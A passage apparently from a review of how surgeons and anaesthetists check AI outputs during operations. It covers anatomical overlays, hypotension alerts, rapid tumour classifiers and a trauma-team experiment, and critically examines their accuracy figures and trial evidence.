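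These are averages over pixels, so they don't show how the misses are distributed. The model might outline a small part of every artery, or all of one artery in seven and none of the others. A partial outline can still be a useful warning. In the trial's fourth patient, the model outlined only the centre of the bulge over the carotid, which put the edge in the wrong place but would still alert a surgeon to the artery.

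An area can also be blank because the model was not trained to recognise what is there. In the first London operation, the model could outline only the sella. Zhang and colleagues' system recognises 11 kinds of instrument and seven organs but no blood vessels, and the user can switch off individual categories to reduce clutter. Surgeons reviewing the oesophagus overlays in de Jong and colleagues' study noticed that lymph nodes and small branches of the aorta were missing. An instrument in front of the anatomy can distort the outline, as happened in London. So the surgeon needs to know before the operation which structures the system can outline and what share of each it usually finds.

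### What the percentage on the label means

The London system calculates the percentage separately for the sella and the carotids by averaging over the outlined pixels, and smooths it over time. Khan and colleagues intended it to indicate the model's confidence in the outline, which they distinguish from accuracy.

In the invented pituitary operation, the "Sella: 92%" on the surgeon's screen is the average probability the model gives to the pixels in the outline. She could easily mistake it for the chance that the outline is right. Suppose the outline contains 1,000 pixels. The model gives 850 of them a probability of 98%, and the 150 along the left edge, over the bulge that worries her, a probability of 58%. The average is 92%, the same as if the model had given every pixel 92%, so she can't tell from the label that the model is less sure about the left edge.

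The average also leaves out everything the model missed. If the model outlines only 136 of a carotid's 1,000 pixels, with 95% certainty, the label reads 95%. If the threshold for drawing an outline is 50%, the label can never fall below 50%, because the average excludes pixels below the threshold.

Even inside the outline, the percentage is only useful if it is calibrated. The test figures allow a rough check. In a calibrated model, the average probability inside the outlines equals the precision, so over many frames the carotid label should average about 54% and the sella label about 85%. If the carotid label usually read 80%, the model would be badly overconfident. Khan and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they leave how surgeons should adjust their reliance on the overlay to the percentage for later studies.

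The Pituitary Foundation, a patient organisation, published an account of the trial co-written by the lead surgeon. According to this account, the percentage lets the surgeon make "well-informed decisions" about how to use the overlay. That seems too strong, because she can't tell from the percentage whether the model has missed an artery. The account also describes the model as very good at recognising hidden structures, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 13.6% for the carotids.

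### The first operations on patients

Khan and colleagues developed their model with 2,157 frames from 110 patients, using 97 patients for training and the other 13 for the test described above. Two trainee neurosurgeons drew the reference outlines, and a consultant spot-checked them. The team set no formal pass mark but considered a Dice score of about 70% for the sella a reasonable minimum. After the test, they retrained the model on all 110 patients, and later on each new trial patient. Retraining probably improved the model, but the figures above describe an earlier version than the ones the team used in surgery.

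A single consultant's team performed all the operations. They had practised with the system on a simulator and heard a briefing on its limitations. In the operating room they used the overlay only for orientation, on the second monitor. The results for the six patients in whom the system worked were:

| Patient | Structures the model could outline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sella | Outline extended over the carotid |
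| 4 | Sella, carotids | Sella accurate; only the centre of the carotid bulge outlined |
| 5 | Sella, carotids | Both satisfactory |
| 6, after two earlier operations | Sella, carotids | Both only partly correct |
| 7, with a recurrent tumour | Sella, carotids | Centre of the sella accurate despite distorted anatomy; no carotid visible |
| 8, with a giant tumour | Sella, carotids | Sella accurate; carotids better than in the previous session |

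The error in the first patient is the dangerous kind, but it isn't surprising, because about 15% of the area the model outlined as sella in testing was something else. The published results record the error but not who noticed it, or whether anyone did before the operation ended. TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) reported that the system had flagged nerves and blood vessels for the team, but the version used in the first operation couldn't outline either.

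The team changed the system between sessions, adding the carotids after the first operation and more training data later. The carotid outlines were unstable from frame to frame at first, despite the smoothing, but later improved. The system was least accurate in a patient whose two earlier operations had altered the anatomy. Surgeons would most want help with patients like this, though one case can't establish a pattern.

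No patient had a vessel or nerve injury. Three needed hormone replacement before they went home, and two needed treatment for low sodium, including one who was operated on without the overlay. These results resemble the hospital's earlier ones. Reviewers who watched the recordings did not find the surgeon significantly distracted, and they rated the relevant stage of surgery at 27.2 out of 30, compared with 28.6 for earlier operations.

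Six operations without an injury can't show that the overlay is safe. Even a system that caused an injury in 39% of operations would have a one in 20 chance of causing none in six. The team also had navigation and Doppler available, so the absence of injuries may have had little to do with the overlay. The researchers compared the outlines with the surgeons' view of the anatomy and concentrated on the model's errors, so they would have learned little about cases where the model was right and the surgeon was wrong.

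### Whether overlays help on images and recordings

The simplest experiments use still images. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked six medical students, 12 trainees and six experts to outline the sella on six clear images. The participants then saw the model's outline on top of their own and could revise their work. The average Dice score rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. Students improved from 66.2% to 78.9%, but experts only from 73.4% to 74.5%. The experts needed less help, since all their original outlines included the centre of the sella.

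Participants sometimes replaced a better outline with a worse one after seeing the model's suggestion, even though they had no time limit and could still see their own answer. Students' scores fell on 22.2% of images and experts' on 16.7%. Experts' scores rose on 36.1% of images, about twice as often as they fell. These percentages are approximate because the paper's counts of changed outlines don't quite match its counts of changed scores.

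A study of gallbladder surgery in Corallino and colleagues' review had a similar result. Four beginners and four experts changed 27% of their annotations after seeing the model's, and 70% of these changes made the annotations safer. They therefore changed about 8% of all annotations without making them safer.

Recorded video is closer to surgery. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) showed 20 surgeons short clips from operations to remove part of the stomach. The surgeons drew the line where they would cut near the pancreas, watched the same clip with an overlay, and drew the line again. Three experts scored the lines without knowing which had been drawn with the overlay. The odds of an unsafe line with the overlay were a quarter of the odds without it. But the surgeons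 always saw the overlay second, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the clip twice.

Their other experiment avoided this problem by showing each surgeon six different cases, three of them with the overlay. Surgeons identified an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner with the overlay, and they found the right artery every time with or without it. The model's IoU for this artery was only 0.28. Evidently a rough outline can direct a surgeon's attention to the right place, where she can recognise the artery herself, but she couldn't use such an outline to decide how close to the artery she may cut.

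In Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, ten trainees answered questions about ten-second clips of gallbladder removal. With an overlay of the area to avoid, they correctly judged where it was safe to start cutting in 90% of answers, up from 58%, and correctly recognised the contour of the gallbladder in 92%, up from 70%. The paper's discussion gives somewhat different percentages, but the improvement is large there too. The questions suited the overlay, since trainees could answer many of them by seeing whether a point fell inside the coloured area.

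The largest of these experiments, *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (Ryu, Kamada and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five recordings of bowel operations with or without an overlay. Three recordings showed real injuries, two to a ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder) and one to the pancreas. Doctors had diagnosed two of these three injuries only after the operation.

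| Recording | Identified the injury: with overlay | Without | Identified it as it happened: with overlay | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The overlay clearly helped with the ureter, but the small difference for the pancreas could be chance. The surgeons didn't simply become more suspicious. In the two recordings without an injury, 12% of surgeons with the overlay reported one, compared with 9.3% and 20% of those without it. But at least four in five surgeons with the overlay still missed the ureter injuries as they happened, even though they knew some recordings contained complications and they only had to watch.

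The three video studies measure how much a generally helpful overlay improves surgeons' performance. None deliberately included wrong outlines, so they don't show how often surgeons would notice one.

### Simulated and live operations

The London group also tested its system on a realistic physical simulator. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 19 neurosurgeons removed a simulated tumour with and without the overlay, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Their average technical skill score was 17.3 without the overlay and 19.8 with it. The 15 trainees improved from 16.6 to 19.2. The paper describes the four experts' performance as stable, but the averages imply that they also gained about two points. Four experts are too few to show much about whether the system helps or hinders them. Participants reported a higher workload with the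 overlay.

The most ambitious report on live surgery, *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence* (Mita, Mineta and colleagues, 2026), describes 54 keyhole repairs of groin hernias at a Japanese hospital. The system, EUREKAα, which Japan approved in April 2024, colours loose connective tissue light blue to show the surgeon where she can separate the layers. Unlike the London team, the surgeon operated from the screen with the overlay.

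The researchers matched 53 of these operations with earlier ones on similar patients. The average operation took 38.5 minutes with the overlay and 49.2 without, and two patients in each group had complications. One surgeon performed every operation. Those with the overlay all took place after May 2025, while the others dated from as early as 2020. A surgeon who has done several hundred more repairs, with a team that has worked together for longer, would probably be faster anyway. Mita and colleagues acknowledge this, and their study design can't show how much of the difference was due to the overlay.

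An earlier evaluation of EUREKAα found a Dice score of 0.46 and a recall of 0.53. If both figures describe the same pixels, precision was about 41%, so the experts had not marked more than half of the area the system coloured. Some of this mismatch is probably disagreement about the edges of wispy tissue. But an overlay that shows where to cut needs high precision, and the surgeon had to judge which parts of the blue area to trust. Since he was highly qualified, the low complication rate may reflect his judgement more than the quality of the outlines.

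Nobody has yet shown that overlays prevent injuries. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 reports on models for gallbladder surgery. Only six showed that a system was workable in the operating room, one followed a system after its introduction, and none found fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. This is partly because the injuries are rare, with major ones occurring in about 0.15–0.36% of operations. A trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%. For the foreseeable future, the case for overlays will probably rest on how they change what surgeons see and do, so it is important to measure those changes properly.

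### Whether the scores match surgeons' judgement

A high Dice score is only useful if it corresponds to something surgeons care about. De Jong and colleagues tested this by showing 26 surgeons 12 clips of oesophagus operations, with the plain and overlaid videos side by side. The surgeons rated the accuracy of 46 overlays of structures such as nerves, airways and the aorta. The researchers had prepared reference outlines for all 8,326 frames, so they could compare the ratings with a range of computed scores.

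Overlap measures, including Dice and IoU, matched the ratings well, as did measures of how steady the outline was from frame to frame. Measures of the distance between the model's edge and the true edge matched the ratings less well overall. Experts' ratings tracked edge accuracy more closely than novices' did, perhaps because experts think about where they would cut.

Some surgeons complained that the model had briefly labelled an airway as a nerve or as the pericardium, the sac around the heart. Such brief errors barely change a Dice score averaged over a whole clip, even though a surgeon can make a cut in one second. The clips averaged about 28 seconds, so if a model with a Dice score of 0.85 got a structure completely wrong for one second, its average would fall only to about 0.82.

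Novices in the oesophagus study, who had performed or assisted in at most ten operations of this type, rated the overlays more generously than the other participants, and their ratings matched the computed scores less closely. In the pituitary studies, less experienced participants gained most from an overlay. So the people who benefit most from an overlay may also be the worst at noticing when it's wrong. The comparison is indirect, because the two groups looked at different operations and nobody in the oesophagus study had to act on what they saw.

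Agreement between scores and ratings is also limited evidence. For the thoracic duct, a vessel that carries lymph through the chest, the reference outlines included the surrounding fat, and several surgeons marked the overlay as wrong because they expected the duct alone. Both the ratings and the reference outlines came from people looking at the same video, so neither can reveal an error that isn't visible in the video.

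### What the camera cannot show

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, without injuring the main duct. Fat or scar tissue often covers both ducts. The camera records only the surface, so a model can only estimate a buried duct's position from where ducts usually lie beneath similarly shaped surfaces.

An anatomical overlay can work well in a typical patient. When Sonoda and colleagues prepared their training images, they drew the upper border of the danger area partly from later images of the same gallbladder, taken after the surgeon had exposed it. The model could therefore learn to predict from the surface what surgeons later found underneath. But if a patient's duct takes an unusual course and nothing on the surface shows it, the model will still put the danger area in the usual place.

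Developers have often left such patients out of their studies. Several of the studies in Corallino and colleagues' review excluded patients with abnormal anatomy, severe inflammation, bleeding or landmarks that were hard to see. Sonoda and colleagues excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation of the gallbladder, and eight of their ten test patients had only gallstones. The published scores are therefore probably too high for operations where the surgeon is least sure of the anatomy.

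The overlay may also be wrong in the same places as the surgeon. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% of them mainly to a visual illusion, and only a few to poor technique. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it. A model learns from outlines that surgeons drew on similar images, so it could mislabel the same duct in the same patient. The overlay would then match the surgeon's mistaken identification, so the match would be very weak evidence that she was right.

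The surgeon can get better evidence from other kinds of imaging than from ordinary video. An X-ray with dye in the bile ducts shows their course, and a fluorescent dye can make them glow under a special camera. Sonoda and colleagues note that the fluorescent dye works less well when a stone blocks the cystic duct or inflammation has thickened the gallbladder wall.

The surgeon can also expose more of the anatomy before she cuts anything important. The standard method is the critical view of safety. She clears the tissue from the area between the gallbladder, the ducts and the liver, separates the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that only two structures enter the gallbladder. This takes longer than reading an overlay, but it lets her see what lies under the fat instead of guessing.

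Surgeons don't always complete this step, even when they believe they have. In a study that Sonoda and colleagues cite, operative notes recorded the critical view in 72% of operations, but reviewers who watched the videos found it in only 35.2%. Cosma and colleagues add that severe inflammation can make the full view unsafe or impossible to obtain. Patients with this condition are also among those on whom developers have tested overlays least.

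## Acting on alerts and rapid diagnoses during surgery

A surgeon can choose when to look at an overlay but not when an alert or a rapid diagnosis arrives, and someone else often sees it first. An anaesthetist can respond to a blood pressure warning by treating the patient without asking the surgeon, and a pathologist interprets a tumour test before the surgeon hears the result. A surgeon leading a trauma team in an emergency department may have to judge the output herself while colleagues are still examining the patient. The time available to check an output ranges from a few seconds to about an hour and a half.

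### Predicting low blood pressure

During major surgery, a thin tube in an artery often records blood pressure continuously, as a wave that rises and falls with each heartbeat. Anaesthetists watch the mean arterial pressure, the average over each heartbeat. They usually try to keep it at 65 mmHg or above, because patients who spend longer below that level have more heart and kidney injuries after surgery.

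The most studied warning system is the Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences. *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software measures 23 features of the latest 20 seconds of the blood pressure wave. It combines them into a score from 0 to 100 using logistic regression, the method behind most conventional risk scores. When the score is above 85, the monitor warns that the mean pressure will probably fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute within the next 15 minutes. The company keeps the 23 features secret, so the anaesthetist can't tell what in the wave set off the warning.

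*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports the developers' first results. Fifteen minutes before an episode of hypotension, the index had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87%, and at five minutes both were 92%. Sensitivity is the share of episodes that the alert precedes, and specificity is the share of uneventful periods without an alert.

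### How many alerts are true

An anaesthetist who hears an alert needs to know how likely it is that the patient's blood pressure is about to fall. This depends on how often such falls occur. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and blood pressure falls after 100 of every 1,000 monitoring periods. The model gives an alert before 85 of those 100 falls. It also gives false alerts in 135 (15%) of the other 900 periods. Of the 220 alerts, 85 are true, or about 39%.

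The share of true alerts drops to 23% if episodes follow only 5% of periods, and rises to 59% if they follow 20%. Better specificity helps much more than better sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 95% increases the share from 39% to only 41%, while raising specificity to 95% increases it to 65%.

The model is more reliable when it gives no alert. This happens in 780 of the 1,000 periods, and an episode follows just 15 of those, or 1.9%. The anaesthetist would have expected 10% without the monitor, so the absence of an alert is quite informative, unlike a blank area on the pituitary overlay. But a sudden bleed can still drop the pressure before any model has time to respond.

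The share of alerts that were true varied widely across studies of the real index. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) lists 13% in the first independent study, around 30% in two larger ones, and 62% in a study that hid the index from the clinicians. When the index is visible, an anaesthetist may respond to an alert by giving a drug that keeps blood pressure up, and the researchers then count a correct alert as false. Michard and colleagues estimate that between one third and two thirds of alerts are false.

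### Whether the index adds to watching the pressure

Critics trace the early results to the way the developers chose their data. The developers counted a stretch of monitoring as uneventful only if the mean pressure stayed above 75 mmHg, and they left out the range between 65 and 75. The pressure before an uneventful stretch also had to be above 75, but the pressure before an episode of hypotension (low blood pressure) did not. In these data, a reading of 74 was therefore always followed by hypotension. A model could learn that rule and get an excellent score, but in a real operation a pressure of 74 often recovers. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* credits this criticism to Enevoldsen and Vistisen, who argued that the data selection made the index depend mainly on the current pressure.

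Michard and colleagues describe a study of 100 patients in which the Hypotension Prediction Index and the current mean arterial pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99. In other studies, the index passed its alert threshold of 85 once the pressure had fallen to about 71–73 mmHg. An anaesthetist could therefore get nearly the same warning by setting an ordinary pressure alarm at 72 mmHg.

*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared alarms based on the index with alarms based on mean arterial pressure in 91 patients, who had 448 episodes of hypotension in total. The clinicians could not see the index during the operations.

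| Alert | Average warning | True alerts | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index reaches 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Index stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.8 minutes | 32% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

Most of the sustained index alert's apparent advantage over the pressure alarms disappeared when the researchers required those alarms to last 40 seconds too. The improvement seems to come from the waiting and not from the 23 features. An anaesthetist can easily wait without any software, by looking at the pressure again 40 seconds later, although this uses up a fair part of a warning that lasts two or three minutes.

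The index could still help in practice, for instance by prompting a busy anaesthetist who would otherwise have left the alarm at 65 mmHg. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, by Mulder, Florax and colleagues, is the protocol for a trial that should test this more directly. The trial randomises 142 patients to an alarm from the index or an alarm at 72 mmHg, and covers part of the screen so that clinicians don't know which one they are hearing. The comparison is different for patients who have only an arm cuff, because a cuff leaves "blind spots" between readings, as *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a trial in caesarean sections, points out. A continuous monitor would remove these blind spots even without a predictive model.

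The blood pressure on the monitor comes from the same wave as the alert, so it can't independently confirm the alert. The anaesthetist has better evidence elsewhere in the room. Michard and colleagues note that the models don't account for the anaesthetic dose, bleeding or what the surgeon is doing. If the surgeon is pressing on a large vein, she can say so and let go, and the blood pressure may recover without a drug. The measuring device can also be wrong. It has to be level with the heart, and if it is 10 cm too high it reads about 7 mmHg too low, so a harmless 78 appears as 71 and triggers an alert. The anaesthetist can rule this out by glancing at the device.

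### Trials of the alerts

Several trials found that patients spent less time with low blood pressure when anaesthetists used the index. Mukkamala and colleagues describe a small trial in hip replacement, where the median number of episodes of low blood pressure was zero with the index and five without it. In another trial, the median time with low blood pressure was 8 minutes with the index and 33 minutes without it.

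A trial with 214 patients found no difference, and the anaesthetists acted on only about half of the alerts. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* gives possible reasons: the warning was too short, the treatment protocol was complicated, or the anaesthetists ignored the warning. Some may have been exercising judgement. If most alerts are false, ignoring half of them is sensible as long as the ones they ignore are false, but the overall result can't show whether they were.

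Preventing low blood pressure is only worthwhile if it prevents injuries. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, a trial in 28 hospitals. When the index passed 80, the anaesthetist was supposed to follow a protocol that used further measurements to choose between fluid and drugs. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the 459 patients assigned to this protocol and 7.0% of the 458 who had usual care. The difference could easily be chance, and the true effect could be anything from nearly halving the risk to raising it by half. The team also didn't record blood pressure during surgery or whether anaesthetists followed the protocol, so the trial can't show whether the alerts were useless or anaesthetists didn't act on them.

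A smaller trial in lung surgery, summarised in *Year in Review 2025*, did record blood pressure. Patients in the index group had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure, but 5 of 75 had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care.

Two large trials of blood pressure targets suggest why, although neither tested the index. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports that the first, with 1,142 patients, compared targets based on each patient's blood pressure during sleep with the routine target of 65. Complications occurred in 34% of patients with personalized targets and 31% of those with the routine target. In the second, doctors used a model before surgery to predict each patient's risk of low pressure and set higher targets for those at higher risk. The researchers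 stopped early, after 3,247 patients, because the trial was very unlikely to show a benefit. Perhaps low pressure is mostly a sign that a patient is already in trouble, or perhaps the extra drugs do about as much harm as the low pressure they prevent.

Mukkamala and colleagues estimated this trade-off for 1,000 patients, assuming one prediction per patient and a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. They estimate that about 20 patients would avoid an injury and 150 would get treatment they didn't need. The estimate of 20 is too high. Their own inputs give about 15 avoided injuries, even if treatment prevents every injury in the patients it reaches. If treatment only lowered those patients' risk to that of patients whose blood pressure never fell, about five would avoid an injury.

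The same review cites evidence that 30 separate minutes of low blood pressure don't raise the risk of kidney injury. An anaesthetist can therefore wait 40 seconds to check whether an alert persists with very little risk to most patients.

### Naming a brain tumour during the operation

Brain surgeons often start an operation without knowing exactly what type of tumour they are removing. According to *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data*, the most immediate use of a diagnosis during surgery is to separate tumours that need an operation from those better treated in other ways. *Artificial intelligence innovations in neurosurgical oncology* adds that how much of the tumour is best removed differs among subtypes of glioma, a common group of brain tumours.

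Some AI systems identify a tumour's type from its DNA. The DNA carries chemical tags called methyl groups, in patterns that differ between tumour types. A nanopore sequencer detects these tags directly as strands of DNA pass through tiny pores, so the first data arrive within minutes. During surgery there is only time to cover a small part of the genome. Sturgeon, a neural network, can work with so little data because its developers trained it on fuller profiles with most of the data removed.

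*Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* reports two tests of Sturgeon, neither of which produced a wrong diagnosis. On 50 stored samples, Sturgeon gave the right diagnosis for 45 within 40 minutes of sequencing and no diagnosis for the other five (10%). In 25 live operations, the whole process, including sample preparation, took less than 90 minutes. Sturgeon gave the right diagnosis in 18 and no diagnosis in the other seven (28%), because it didn't reach its confidence threshold.

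The lack of errors is encouraging, but 18 correct answers are not many. A system whose confident answers were wrong 15% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting 18 right in a row. The missing answers have one advantage over guesses presented as diagnoses, because a surgeon who hears "no result" knows that she has to rely on other evidence.

Later systems combine several models. *ROBIN* (Deacon, Cahyani and colleagues, 2025) ran Sturgeon and two other classifiers on samples from 50 operations in Nottingham and had results in under two hours. After 24 hours of sequencing, the top classification agreed with the final diagnosis in 45 cases (90%), but by then the operations were long over. In one case the early classification was right and the later one wrong.

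The errors had two main causes. Some tumours belonged to types that experts defined only after the classifiers' training data were assembled, and some samples contained too little tumour. Running three classifiers gives limited protection against either problem, because all three were trained on the same reference collection and analyse the same DNA. If a tumour type is missing from the collection, all three can misclassify it.

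Another system, Rapid-CNS², provides an early classification and then a fuller molecular report. *Neurooncology* describes its validation on 301 samples, including 18 that the team sequenced during surgery. The full report took 30 to 40 hours on average, which is too late for the operation but much faster than the usual weeks. The system's companion classifier, MNP-Flex, covers 184 tumour classes, so fewer tumours should lack a correct label.

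AI can also classify images of the tissue. Stimulated Raman histology is a form of microscopy that images fresh tissue without staining, and a neural network trained on these images can suggest a diagnosis in less than three minutes. A related system, FastGlioma, is designed to detect tumour cells left at the edge of the cavity rather than to name the tumour. A diagnosis based on images is less detailed than one based on DNA, but it causes little delay and gives the surgeon a different kind of evidence.

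### Who checks the diagnosis, and with what

The pathologist does most of the checking. The standard method during surgery is to smear or freeze a little tissue and look at it under a microscope. In Nottingham, the neuropathologist did this while colleagues were extracting the DNA, and chose the best of three samples from different parts of the tumour, avoiding dead tissue and areas with few tumour cells. One smear showed a cancer that had spread from elsewhere in the body, and the team removed that patient from the study. This check can therefore catch an unsuitable sample before the AI produces any output.

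The pathologist can also check the classification against the gains and losses of whole chromosome arms, which the sequencer reports alongside it. If the tumor is classified as an oligodendroglioma, for example, two particular arms should be missing. Their absence is good evidence that the classification is right, but because it comes from the same sample, it can't show whether the surgeon took that sample from the wrong place.

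The surgeon knows the patient's age, what the scans show, what the tumour looks like and where the sample came from. If the result is "normal tissue" and she took the sample from the tumour's edge, she can send another. If the classifier names a slow-growing tumour but scans from the last two months show rapid growth, she should tell the pathologist, who may not have seen them. She usually can't judge the methylation pattern herself, and doesn't need to. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH-Mutant Gliomas* similarly says the technology may complement a smear or frozen section but should not replace them.

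It is still unclear how much a fast result improves operations. Deacon and colleagues used their results only for research, and no surgeon changed an operation because of them. The case for Sturgeon is that a surgeon who knows the tumor type during surgery could avoid damaging healthy brain for little benefit, or avoid a second operation to remove remaining tumor.

### An experiment with trauma decisions

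Trauma teams lack the degree of control over a patient's condition that people usually have when they check a blood pressure alert or a tumour diagnosis. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested AI support for trauma teams with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers from six US health systems.

Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. In each case, a recording of about a minute and a half gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which a statistical model's risk estimate for at least one of the two decisions was near the middle of its range.

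In three cases participants had no AI support. In three, a display summarised the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the display also showed a predicted risk and a recommendation for each decision after the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that nine of each participant's 12 recommendations were right. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. They excluded one person because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions.

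| | No AI support | Summary | Summary and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 204 | 204 | 408 |
| Correct, when the final answer came during the recording | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Correct, when it came afterwards | 55% | 65% | 68% |
| Odds of a correct decision, relative to no support | 1 | 1.26 | 1.80 |

Only the improvement with recommendations was statistically significant, and recommendations were not significantly better than the summary alone. Part of their apparent benefit may be luck. The two AI displays were the same during the recording, before any recommendation appeared, yet participants who settled on an answer in that period were right in 64% of cases with one display and 55% with the other. Some of this gap may arise because people who later changed a wrong answer are not counted in this group, but only 16 answers went from wrong to right after a recommendation.

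Participants hurried, giving about half of their first answers before hearing any examination findings. They changed only 11% of answers. In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. AI support did not measurably change how long they took, and they ran out of time in only eight decisions.

When participants did see a wrong recommendation, they still made the right decision in 36 of 71 cases (51%). When they saw a right one, they went against it in 69 of 203 (34%). In the terms used earlier, d was 0.51 and f was 0.34, which seems to meet the minimum standard for meaningful judgement. But with a yes-or-no decision, a gap between d and f can come entirely from the person's own opinion of the patient, with no check of the output. For example, someone who never looked at the display and was right 60% of the time would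 go against 60% of the wrong recommendations and 40% of the right ones.

Participants' changes of mind are better evidence that they checked the recommendations. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers after seeing a right recommendation, and abandoned two of 31 right answers after seeing a wrong one. It is encouraging that they changed a larger share of their wrong answers, though the numbers are small. Of the 12 participants who hadn't yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, six followed it.

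Participants would have done better overall by accepting every recommendation, which would have made them right 75% of the time. They couldn't have known this because nobody had told them the system's accuracy. Telling them might have helped more than any effort to judge the individual output, as Cahill and colleagues would predict.

Eighteen participants said they had taken the recommendations into account, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency doctor found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting" and wanted to know whose decisions the system had learned from. A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid to contradict the system in a real emergency, and others worried about the legal consequences of overriding it. Few had doubts about the summary, which one called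 "pretty objective". However, a summary can also mislead by highlighting the wrong finding or omitting something that nobody has measured yet.

The experiment took place online, and each participant decided alone. A real trauma leader can ask a colleague to repeat a measurement, but must also deal with noise, interruptions and a dying child. Experiments outside trauma care have varied the timing of the advice.

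### Responses that can and cannot be undone

How sure the team should be before acting on an output depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let q be the chance that the output is right, B the benefit of acting on it if it is, and H the harm of acting on it if it isn't. Acting is better than not acting when q·B is greater than (1−q)·H, or

q > H / (H + B)

| Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Certainty needed |
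|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times as large | 83% |
| 20 times as large | 95% |

An alert that is correct 39% of the time can justify a small dose of a short-acting drug if the harm of an unnecessary dose is no more than about two thirds of the benefit of a needed one. The anaesthetist can watch the drug's effect and stop giving it, whereas fluid is harder to remove. Even reversible treatment has drawbacks when alerts are frequent. Michard and colleagues note that several studies found more high blood pressure in patients monitored with the index, probably from overtreatment.

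Suppose a surgeon has removed most of a brain tumour, but a thin layer remains on the part of the brain that controls the patient's right hand. Removing the layer would permanently weaken the hand. If the tumour is type A, removal should also lengthen the patient's life. If it is type B, radiotherapy would treat the remaining layer, so removal would weaken the hand without any benefit. Suppose the surgeon considers that harm 20 times as large as the benefit of removal for type A. She then needs to be about 95% certain that the tumour is type A. If the classifier's result is type A and such results are right 90% of the time, that isn't enough to justify removing the layer.

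A smear could help the surgeon decide whether to go on. Suppose that smears look like type A in 90% of type A tumours and 20% of type B tumours. If this one does, the odds of type A rise from 9:1 to about 40:1, a probability of 98%, and she can go on. If it doesn't, the odds fall to about even, and she should stop. These values are invented, and the calculation assumes that the smear and the classifier make their mistakes independently, which they may not if both samples came from the same poor piece of tissue.

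Stopping has downsides too, but she can partly reverse that decision. If the full molecular report the next day shows type A, she can offer a second operation, with the risks of another anaesthetic and more scarring. She can also reduce how much depends on the fast result by sending the sample as soon as she reaches the tumour. While the sequencer runs, she removes the parts she would need to remove under every likely diagnosis and leaves the layer over the hand area until last. This doesn't work if one of the likely diagnoses requires no removal. She then has to wait before going further, and a smear or an image-based result within minutes is more useful to her than a more detailed answer in an hour and a half.

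## How time pressure and workload change reliance on AI

A surgeon who leaves the layer over the hand area until last has more time to judge a diagnosis before acting on it, but often she can't delay like this. Experiments have tested how people use AI outputs when time is short, and the most detailed results come from pathologists. With a time limit, the pathologists moved their answers further towards the AI's, but they did not abandon correct judgements for wrong AI answers any more often than without one. Participants in this and most similar experiments sat at a computer, and in several they were members of the public, so the results apply only indirectly to a surgeon during an operation.

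### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation. Counting the cells would be more accurate but would take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

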